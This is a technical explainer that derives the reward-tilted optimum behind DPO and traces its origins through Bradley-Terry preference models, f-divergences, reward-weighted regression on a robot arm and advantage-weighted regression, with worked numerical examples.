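# Reward-weighted regression, f-divergence minimisation and the implicit reward in DPO

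## Preferences, rewards and the distribution these methods aim at

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to score answers and then a second model to produce answers that score highly.

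The shortcut depends on a formula that links a reward function to the model that does best under it, which Rafailov and colleagues credit to two older lines of research. Reward-weighted regression trains a model to imitate its own outputs, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. f-divergence minimisation trains a model to match a target distribution, using a measure of distance that the designer chooses. The distribution that connects all of this work is the starting model's, reweighted towards answers with high reward.

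### Policies and preferences

A policy is a probability distribution over actions, given a situation. For a robot arm, the situation might be the position of the joints and the action might be a motor command. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. Anyone who has the model can therefore draw answers from it and compute the exact probability of any particular answer, including one that a person wrote.

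Training starts from the reference model π_ref and should keep the policy close to it. A reward r(x,y) is a number that measures how good answer y is for prompt x. Sometimes a program can compute it, for instance by checking whether code compiles. Nobody can write such a program for tact or helpfulness, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. Preference data record each choice as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The rejected one suggests only saying that there wasn't enough time, and adds that professors have to deal with it.

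To get from choices to numbers, nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The model is much older than language models. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first documented it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

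Two arguments support the choice of the logistic curve. The first supposes that the judge perceives each answer's reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the formula above follows exactly, as Zeng and colleagues show. The second, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Good in 1955, is that odds should multiply along a chain, and Bradley-Terry is the model with that property. If the odds of A beating B are 2.7 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are the same, then the odds of A beating C should be about 7.3 to 1.

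The model fails when preferences break the multiplication rule. Suppose annotators prefer a short answer to a formal one, the formal one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one, 70% of the time in each case. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that real preferences can be circular like this, and that they also drift over time, depend on framing, and mix several qualities that the reward reduces to one number. Annotators also often disagree with each other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% and 72% between annotators in two RLHF projects. These rates alone are not evidence against Bradley-Terry, which predicts frequent disagreement when rewards are close. But the model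 treats all disagreement as noise around one shared reward, so it can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposite preferences from one undecided group.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so preference data cannot determine the overall level of a reward.

RLHF has three phases. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers to get π_ref. They then sample pairs of answers from π_ref, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to the labels by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In the last phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy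 optimization (PPO), samples answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it near π_ref. PPO also needs a critic, another model that estimates the expected reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the critic takes extra computation and memory, and lists newer reinforcement learning methods that do without one.

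### Reward minus a penalty, and its exact optimum

The last phase of RLHF maximises, for each prompt,

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The temperature β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so reward dominates when β is small.

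Korbak, Perez and Buckley observe that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration, because any probability placed on a lower-scoring text reduces the average reward. Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical reason for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text.

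Finding the policy that maximises J takes four steps.

1. Both sums in J run over the same answers with the same weights, so they merge:

   J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

2. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

   J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ).

3. This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but it does not add up to one. Call its sum the normaliser, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

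   π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

4. Substituting Z(x) π_r(y|x) for the denominator gives

   J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments coincide. The unique best policy is therefore π_r, the reward-tilted target, and its score is β log Z(x). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that this argument needs no calculus. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses calculus instead, differentiating J under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must have the same value for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would raise J. Solving for π gives the same exponential formula.

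Step 4 holds for every policy, including those a neural network can represent, so maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same problem as minimising KL(π‖π_r). *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this as a theorem and notes that Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum in 2019 without deriving it. The formula is older. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and robot learning was using exponential weights of this kind by 2007. Dymetman's view is that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The optimum has the same form wherever the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks of correctness, but notes that PPO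 and related methods optimise only approximations of J.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning, because maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without maximising a reward work well. This is a good argument about where the benefit comes from, but, as they acknowledge, it is less helpful for choosing β and does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

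An answer with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability under the target, whatever its reward. Z(x) is also hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around 10^510 answers of 100 tokens. Z(x) can be estimated by sampling, since it equals the average of exp(r/β) over answers drawn from π_ref, but when β is small a few rare high-reward answers dominate that average and the estimate becomes poor. The methods handle Z(x) in very different ways. DPO makes it cancel by solving the formula for the reward in terms of the policy.

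### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The most probable answer under the reference model, A, has the lowest reward.

The tilted weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ ≈ 0.82 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing them by their sum, Z ≈ 2.79, gives a target distribution of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Here is how that target compares with two alternatives.

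| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reward-tilted target | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

The target scores 1.03, which equals log Z, as derived. A policy that always gives the best answer scores lower than the unchanged reference model. The calculus condition also holds, since r − log(π_r/π_ref) equals 1.03 for A, B and C.

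The target depends strongly on the temperature. At β = 0.5 it is roughly 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, while at β = 5 it is 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, close to the model's starting distribution. Adding 10 to all three rewards would multiply Z by e^(10/β) and leave the target unchanged. Like the Bradley-Terry model, the target does not depend on the overall level of the reward.

### Measuring distance with an f-divergence

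The KL divergence belongs to a large family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and two distributions p and q over the same answers. The f-divergence between them is

D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p/q)],

the average of f over answers drawn from q, applied to the ratio of the two probabilities. If p = q, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Otherwise it cannot fall below 0. The ratio p/q averages to 1 under q (provided q covers everything p does), and for a convex f the average of f is at least f of the average.

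In the table below, p is the model, q is the target and t is p/q. The functions match those in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023). The last two columns give the distance to the target in the three-answer example.

| Divergence | f(t) | Reference model to target | Always C to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(target‖model) | −log t | 0.32 | infinite |
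| Reverse KL, KL(model‖target) | t log t | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Textbooks often halve the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which only changes its scale. Swapping p and q amounts to replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t), which turns one KL direction into the other but leaves total variation and Jensen-Shannon unchanged. Papers use conflicting names for the KL directions. Zeng and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) "forward", whereas Go and colleagues use "reverse" for a KL whose first argument is the model.

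Forward KL averages over the target's answers. It is large when the model almost never gives an answer that the target gives often, and infinite when the model never gives it, as happened with "always C". Giving answers that the target avoids increases forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from the others. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so giving answers that the target avoids increases it a lot, while leaving out part of what the target covers increases it fairly little.

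Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make this exact for outputs that fall into two separate regions. Let the target put weight a on one region and the model put weight b there, with everything inside the regions already correct. Then

forward KL = a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)),

and reverse KL is the same expression with a and b swapped. Suppose the target splits evenly and the model drops the region entirely, so a = 0.5 and b = 0. Forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69. If instead the target has nothing there and the model wastes half its probability on it, forward KL is 0.69 and reverse KL is infinite.

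Forward KL does not by itself protect old skills. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that fine-tuning on new data alone, which is forward KL towards the new data, drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, while reverse KL towards a mixture of old and new keeps it. However, the two objectives have different targets, which explains much of the result. If the fine-tuning data includes some old examples, forward KL gives the old behaviour a weight equal to their share of the data.

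If a model could match its target perfectly, the choice of f would not affect where training ends, because every divergence in the table is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Go and colleagues give two reasons why the choice matters in practice. A real network may be unable to represent the target, and then each divergence leads to a different compromise. Some divergences may also be easier to minimise by gradient descent.

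An f-divergence can enter preference training in three places. Go and colleagues use it as the distance between the model and an explicit target, which is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) in the example. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the penalty for leaving the reference model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). D_f(π‖π_ref) then replaces the KL term in J, and the optimum is generally no longer an exponential tilt. An f-divergence can also measure the difference between the chosen and the rejected answers. If two answers are drawn independently from the reference model in the example and a Bradley-Terry judge picks one, with a coin flip if they are identical, the chosen answers follow a distribution of about (0.35, 0.34, 0.30) over A, B and C, and the rejected answers one of about (0.65, 0.26, 0.10). The total variation distance between the two is 0.29, and it would be zero if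 the judge picked at random.

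## Reward-weighted regression on a robot arm, 2007

An engineer may want a robot arm's hand to trace a figure of eight through the air, but the controller can only send commands to the motors at the joints. Roboticists call the translation from hand movements to motor commands operational space control. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, set out to learn this translation from recordings of the arm's own movements. Their algorithm, reward-weighted regression (RWR), began one of the two lines of work that Rafailov and colleagues credit for DPO's formula.

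### An arm without a model

Engineers can write the translation as a formula if they know the arm's inertia, the forces acting on it, and the Jacobian (the matrix that relates joint velocities to the hand's velocity). Small errors in these quantities can make the system unstable. In the longer journal version, *Learning to Control in Operational Space*, Peters and Schaal (2008) attribute such errors to hydraulic hoses, cable bundles and friction, which nobody can model well on a lightweight arm. They wanted a controller that did not need the inertia, the forces or the Jacobian.

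Ordinary supervised learning struggles here because most arms have more joints than the task requires. Peters and Schaal illustrate this with a robot made of two sliding links, whose hand position is the sum of the two link positions. To simplify their example slightly, suppose the hand's acceleration is the sum of the two motor commands. If the task calls for an acceleration of 2, the commands (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are all correct, and a regression will learn whichever mixture the recording contains. Rotating joints make this worse because the average of two correct commands, recorded in very different postures, can push the hand in a wrong direction.

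Peters and Schaal therefore divided the range of postures and speeds into small regions and fitted a linear controller in each. Within a region the arm behaves almost linearly, so an average of correct commands is still correct. But controllers in neighbouring regions could still pick different solutions, and the arm needed one rule for choosing among them. Earlier work by Peters and others had shown that many standard control laws pick the command that does the task at the lowest cost

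C(a) = (a − a₀)ᵀ N (a − a₀),

where a₀ is a default command, such as a pull towards a rest posture, and the matrix N sets how much effort by each motor counts. With a₀ = 0 and equal motors, the three commands above cost 4, 4 and 2, so every controller should prefer (1, 1).

This makes the problem one of reinforcement learning with immediate rewards. The state s consists of the posture, the velocities and the desired acceleration. The policy chooses a command a and receives the reward −C(a), with no later consequences to consider. A prompt, an answer and a score have the same structure. In the training data, the hand always accelerates as desired, because whatever acceleration a command produced is taken as the desired one. Every recorded command is therefore a correct solution to some task, and the reward only has to distinguish commands with low C(a) from those with high C(a).

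Existing algorithms for immediate rewards did not suit a physical robot. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods too slow for real-time learning, and they worried that random search would propose unsafe movements. They wanted a method close to linear regression.

### Treating rewards as probabilities

Peters and Schaal built on Dayan and Hinton's *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997), which analyses the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton published in 1989. The rule can change the parameters a great deal in one update, rather than following a gradient in small steps, yet Dayan and Hinton found conditions that guarantee an increase in the mean reward. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a general method from 1977 for fitting statistical models when part of the data is hidden.

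The mapping requires positive rewards, which act as an improper probability (one that need not add up to one). Each action a can be treated as leading to a "success" with probability proportional to its payoff u(a), so a policy's mean payoff is proportional to its overall chance of success. Given a success, Bayes' rule makes the probability that action a led to it proportional to π(a)u(a). EM refits the policy to these probabilities and repeats.

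For a single state, let J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) u(a) be the mean payoff of a policy with parameters θ, and let π_k be the current policy, with parameters θ_k. One round has four steps.

1. Take any distribution q over actions, then multiply and divide by it:

   log J(θ) = log Σ_a q(a) · [π_θ(a) u(a) / q(a)].

2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

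   log J(θ) ≥ Σ_a q(a) [log π_θ(a) + log u(a) − log q(a)].

   Call the right-hand side F(q, θ). It is a lower bound on log J.

3. Expectation step: keep θ at θ_k and choose the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The answer is

   q(a) = π_k(a) u(a) / Σ_b π_k(b) u(b).

   With this q, the ratio in square brackets in step 1 is the same for every action, so the bound touches log J(θ_k) exactly.

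4. Maximization step: keep q and choose new parameters that raise the bound. Only log π_θ(a) depends on θ, so θ_{k+1} maximises Σ_a q(a) log π_θ(a).

The mean payoff cannot fall, because log J(θ_{k+1}) ≥ F(q, θ_{k+1}) ≥ F(q, θ_k) = log J(θ_k). There is no learning rate to tune.

A robot cannot try every action and instead draws samples from π_k. Likely actions already appear more often among the samples, so the factor π_k(a) drops out of the weights and sample i gets the weight w_i = u_i / Σ_j u_j. The maximization step becomes maximum likelihood on these samples, with better samples counting for more.

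This step minimises the forward KL divergence from q to the new policy. If the payoff is exp(r/β), then q(a) = π_k(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, which is the reward-tilted target with the latest policy in place of the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents EM for control in this form, as multiplying the previous policy by the exponentiated return, normalising, and fitting the new policy by weighted maximum likelihood. The normaliser is easy to handle because the sum of the sampled weights can be used in its place.

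### One update by hand

Peters and Schaal used a Gaussian policy. Its mean is φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state, and its variance σ² determines how far the policy explores around that mean. The log-probability of an action under a Gaussian is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the mean, so weighted maximum likelihood turns into weighted least squares:

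θ_{k+1} = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY.

The rows of Φ hold the features of the sampled states, the rows of Y hold the sampled actions, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights w_i. For a one-dimensional action, the new σ² is the weighted average of the squared residuals.

In an example with one state and a single feature equal to 1, three sampled actions, 0, 1 and 2, have payoffs 1, 3 and 6. Dividing the payoffs by their total of 10 gives the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. ΦᵀWΦ is the sum of the weights, 1, and ΦᵀWY = 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, so the new mean is 1.5, compared with 1 for the unweighted samples. The new variance is 0.1 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the unweighted samples.

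In this one-state case the new mean always lies between the smallest and largest actions the robot has already tried. This suits a machine that can damage itself, and Peters and Schaal list the absence of dangerous jumps among the method's main advantages. But if the best action were 5, the policy would need several updates to reach it, and with few samples its variance could shrink to almost nothing on the way.

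### Turning a cost into a weight

The arm's reward is −C(a), which is never positive, so it cannot serve as a weight. Adding a constant would fix this if the cost had an upper limit, but a quadratic cost has none. Peters and Schaal instead passed the reward through the transformation

u_τ(r) = τ exp(−τr), for r > 0.

In this function, r must stand for a positive cost, because the function decreases as r grows and would otherwise give the largest weight to the lowest reward. The paper's one-dimensional example confirms this reading, since the exponent there contains a quadratic cost. The 2008 article also confirms it, stating that the exponential function turns the cost into a reward. The weight of a command a with cost C(a) is therefore proportional to exp(−τC(a)). If r instead denotes the reward −C(a), this is exp(r/β) with β = 1/τ.

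The algorithm also refits τ in every round by maximising the same lower bound. The part of the bound that contains τ is Σ_i w_i (log τ − τC_i). Setting its derivative to zero gives

τ_{k+1} = 1 / Σ_i w_i C_i,

so the new temperature 1/τ equals the weighted average cost. The factor τ in front of the exponential is essential here. Without it the bound would contain only −τC_i, and the best choice would be τ = 0, which weights all commands equally.

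If τ is fixed, the commands get nearly equal weights once they are all fairly good. Suppose three sampled commands have costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. With τ = 1, their normalised weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the lowest-cost command gets hardly more weight than the others. The update raises τ to about 43, and the weights become 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14.

Peters and Schaal wrote that a transformation of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that this is false when rewards are random. In their counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.67, so the first action is better. Under the transformation 3^r, the first action is worth 3 and the second is worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 9 ≈ 3.67, so the algorithm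 would learn to choose the second. The arm does not have this problem because its cost is a fixed function of the state and the command, and a monotonic transformation cannot change which command has the lowest cost. The transformation may still change the compromise reached by a Gaussian policy that has to stay noisy or cannot produce the best command in every state.

### Results in simulation

The evidence for adapting τ comes from a problem with a one-dimensional state and action, where the policy had to find the best linear rule. Peters and Schaal report that an adaptive τ made learning about four times faster than a fixed one and helped avoid local optima.

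They then trained two simulated arms, a planar one with three degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) and a model of the SARCOS master arm with seven. Each began with "motor babbling", random movements between joint positions under a simple controller, which supplied data for the first regressions. A separate model learned to predict the hand's acceleration and divided the state space into regions as it learned. Each region had its own controller and τ. After the first regressions, the learned controller ran the arm, with Gaussian noise for exploration.

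After about two hours of real-time training, the smaller arm tracked a figure of eight closely, and its motor commands almost matched those of the analytical formula. The larger arm trained for about six hours. Its hand tracked almost as well, but its joint commands were further from the optimal ones, which Peters and Schaal attribute to the larger space and to insufficient training and tuning. The analytical formula is a demanding baseline in a simulator because it uses an exact model of the arm. But the experiments include no other learning algorithm on either arm, so they don't test the claim that gradient methods would be too slow.

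The 2007 paper has no result on a physical robot; work on the real SARCOS arm was still in progress. The journal version reports that 60 minutes were enough for the simulated seven-joint arm, and adds a test on a physical Mitsubishi PA-10. On the PA-10, the controllers set joint velocities, which is easier than setting motor torques. Peters and Schaal trained the predictive models beforehand around a rest posture, but the controllers learned while the arm traced its first figure of eight. The controllers needed only tiny exploration noise, and their tracking came close to that of the analytical method.

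### Repeated updates and a fixed reference

Each round of RWR tilts the policy from the previous round. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the first round gives the reward-tilted target of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The second round multiplies those probabilities by 1, e and e² again and normalises them, which gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Because the exponentials multiply, N rounds at temperature β are equivalent to one round at β/N, so two rounds here give the target at β = 0.5.

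In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove the general statement for image generators that train on their own weighted samples. If the model fits each round perfectly, the distribution after N rounds is proportional to the starting distribution times the N-th power of the weight. If the weights are also positive and there is a single best sample, the distribution collapses onto that sample as N grows. In *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) similarly contrast the optimum of RWR, which puts all its probability on the highest-reward sequence, with a fixed distribution proportional to exponentiated reward, which gives every sequence some probability.

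When training always samples from the reference model, the weight exp(r/β) gives a fixed, reward-tilted target. Samples from the current policy π_k need the weight exp(r/β) × π_ref/π_k to give the same target. RWR samples from the current policy but omits the factor π_ref/π_k, so its target changes as the policy does.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a weighted-regression method for language models, combines the two by penalising distance from a fixed reference and from the current policy. If β is the weight of the first penalty and η the weight of the second, its best next policy is proportional to

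π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · π_k^(η/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)).

With exact updates and fixed rewards, repeating this rule does not cause collapse. Setting the next policy equal to the current one and solving gives π_ref exp(r/β) / Z, the ordinary reward-tilted target. The second penalty only slows the approach to that target. The table tracks the three answers under each scheme, with β = 1 and η = 1.

| Round | Update from the latest policy | Fixed reference only | Penalties towards both |
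|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.31, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.93 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.30, 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.19, 0.30, 0.52 |

Collapse is the right outcome for the arm, because one command has the lowest cost in each state and any spread around it wastes effort. The adaptive τ speeds up the collapse by lowering the temperature as the average cost falls. Spread can help during learning, though. In *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching* (1995), Sabes and Jordan trained small networks towards the fixed distribution exp(r/T)/Z, and proposed starting with a high temperature T and lowering it as performance improved. One task was to learn the absolute value function with two linear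 units, and every run succeeded even with T held constant. REINFORCE, a standard gradient method that maximises reward alone, succeeded in 48% of runs, and in most of its failures it had stopped using one of the two units.

DPO needs a fixed reference model because its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), compares the trained policy with one known starting model. If π_ref changed every round, the reward would have no stable meaning.

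### The 2021 proof of convergence

EM never lowers the mean payoff, but in general it can stop at a local optimum or saddle point instead of reaching the maximum. For 14 years nobody showed when RWR avoids this. Štrupl and colleagues then proved that, under certain conditions, RWR always converges to the best policy.

They treat the general problem, in which an action can affect later states. Let Q_n(s,a) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π_n. Let V_n(s) be the average of Q_n(s,a) over the policy's own actions. The exact RWR update is

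π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) Q_n(s,a) / V_n(s).

Each update raises the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average and lowers it for those that do worse. With immediate rewards, each update increases the mean reward by exactly the variance of the reward divided by its mean. If the rewards in the three-answer example are raised to 1, 2 and 3, so that all are positive, the starting mean is 1.70 and the variance is 0.61, so the first update adds 0.36 and brings the mean to 2.06. The mean stops growing only when every action the policy still uses earns the same reward.

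The policy converges because each update multiplies the odds of B against C by the ratio of their rewards, here 2/3, so the probability of B shrinks geometrically. When actions affect later states, the ratios change as the policy changes. Štrupl and colleagues show that the values still rise steadily to a limit, that the ratios of worse actions to the best ones eventually stay below one, and that the limit satisfies the equation that defines an optimal policy.

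The proof holds only under strict conditions. The sets of states and actions must be compact (closed and bounded, if they are continuous), and rewards must be positive and vary continuously. The starting policy must give every action some probability. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution, which rules out fitting a neural network or a linear model. The proof allows shifting and scaling the reward but no nonlinear transformation, because of the gambling counterexample.

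With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimum shrinks at least geometrically, and Štrupl and colleagues give an example where it shrinks no faster. With continuous actions it can shrink more slowly. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the speed. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the odds of B against C halve in fewer than two rounds, but with 11, 12 and 13 they take almost nine. Exponential weights avoid this problem because they depend only on differences between rewards.

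Štrupl and colleagues checked the theorem on a small grid of four rooms, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0.001 for any other move. On average over 100 random starting policies, the learned policy converged smoothly to the optimum. They computed the values from the grid's known rules, so the experiment confirms the exact update but does not test learning from samples.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives explicit bounds on the number of rounds needed. This improves on the 2021 rate, which holds only after an unspecified number of rounds. The paper covers the RWR update under the name success conditioning, which recalls the imagined successes in the EM derivation. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves convergence to the best action for a simplified model of self-training.

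The algorithm that Peters and Schaal ran on their arms does not meet the conditions of the 2021 proof, because it fits Gaussian policies to a limited number of samples and transforms the payoff nonlinearly with a parameter, τ, that changes every round. The EM guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to the transformed payoff, and refitting τ can raise that payoff without improving any command. These gaps did little visible harm on a robot with well-chosen local regions, but RWR performed poorly with neural-network policies in experiments published in 2019.

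## Advantage-weighted regression, 2019

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran those experiments in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* while adapting RWR to neural networks. Their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), keeps the weighted maximum-likelihood update of 2007 but starts from a different problem, which is to improve the policy as much as possible without moving it far from the policy that produced the data. Two earlier control algorithms had started from the same problem.

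Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, maximised expected return under a limit ε on the KL divergence between the new policy's state-action distribution and that of the observed data. The optimum again has exponential weights, but the designer now chooses ε, which determines the temperature. In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.32 gives a temperature of 1, and a limit of 0.013 gives a temperature of 5. Even with the limit, learning could converge prematurely. A simulated table tennis robot learning to choose between strokes could stall at about 39% successful hits when it began at 24%, while a better starting policy led to as much as 59%.

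*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) added a critic, a neural network that learns Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The critic lets MPO score many actions in a state without executing any of them. MPO weights these actions by exp(Q/η), using a KL limit to set the temperature η, then trains the policy network to imitate the weighted actions under a second KL limit. On a simulated parkour course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to match what PPO achieved with about a million.

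AWR is simpler than both. It has no Q-function, keeps the temperature β fixed, and trains both of its networks by ordinary regression.

### From a limit on change to weighted imitation

Let μ be the sampling policy, which produced the data. Let R(s,a) be the return, the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following μ. V(s) is the average of R(s,a) over actions drawn from μ, and the advantage A(s,a) = R(s,a) − V(s) is how much the return from a exceeds that average. The derivation has four steps.

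1. Express the improvement through advantages. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, then

   J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a),

   where d_π(s) is the discounted number of visits that π makes to state s. The equation holds because the expected advantage at step t equals the expected value of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a trajectory, every V cancels except the one for the starting state. What remains is the return of π minus the value of the starting state under μ.

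2. Replace d_π with d_μ, because nobody knows which states π will visit before running it. This approximation is good only if the two policies are similar, so the average of KL(π‖μ) over μ's states must stay below a limit ε.

3. Turn the limit into a penalty with weight β. Each state then has its own problem, which is to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) − β KL(π‖μ). This is the RLHF objective with μ as the reference model and the advantage as the reward, so the optimum is

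   π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s).

4. Fit a neural network π_θ to π* by minimising the forward KL divergence, which is

   KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ_a π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) − Σ_a π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s).

   Only the second sum depends on θ. Substituting the formula for π* turns the fit into maximising

   Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a μ(a|s) · [exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)] · log π_θ(a|s).

d_μ(s) and μ(a|s) describe how often each state and action occur in the data, so an average over recorded actions estimates the sum, and the projection onto a neural network is weighted maximum likelihood. Rearranging the formula in step 3 gives A = β log(π*/μ) + β log Z(s), so the advantage equals DPO's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the state. AWR estimates advantages and trains a policy from them, whereas DPO uses the relation to express the reward in terms of the policy.

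Step 4 changes the objective by minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(π*‖π_θ). Maximising the penalised advantage directly over the network's parameters would instead minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ‖π*). The two give the same answer if the network can represent π*, but can differ otherwise. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (action −1) or on the right (action +1), while action 0 causes a collision. If π* splits evenly between the two sides, a Gaussian policy fitted by forward KL has its mean at 0, so its most likely action is a collision. A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL would concentrate on one side.

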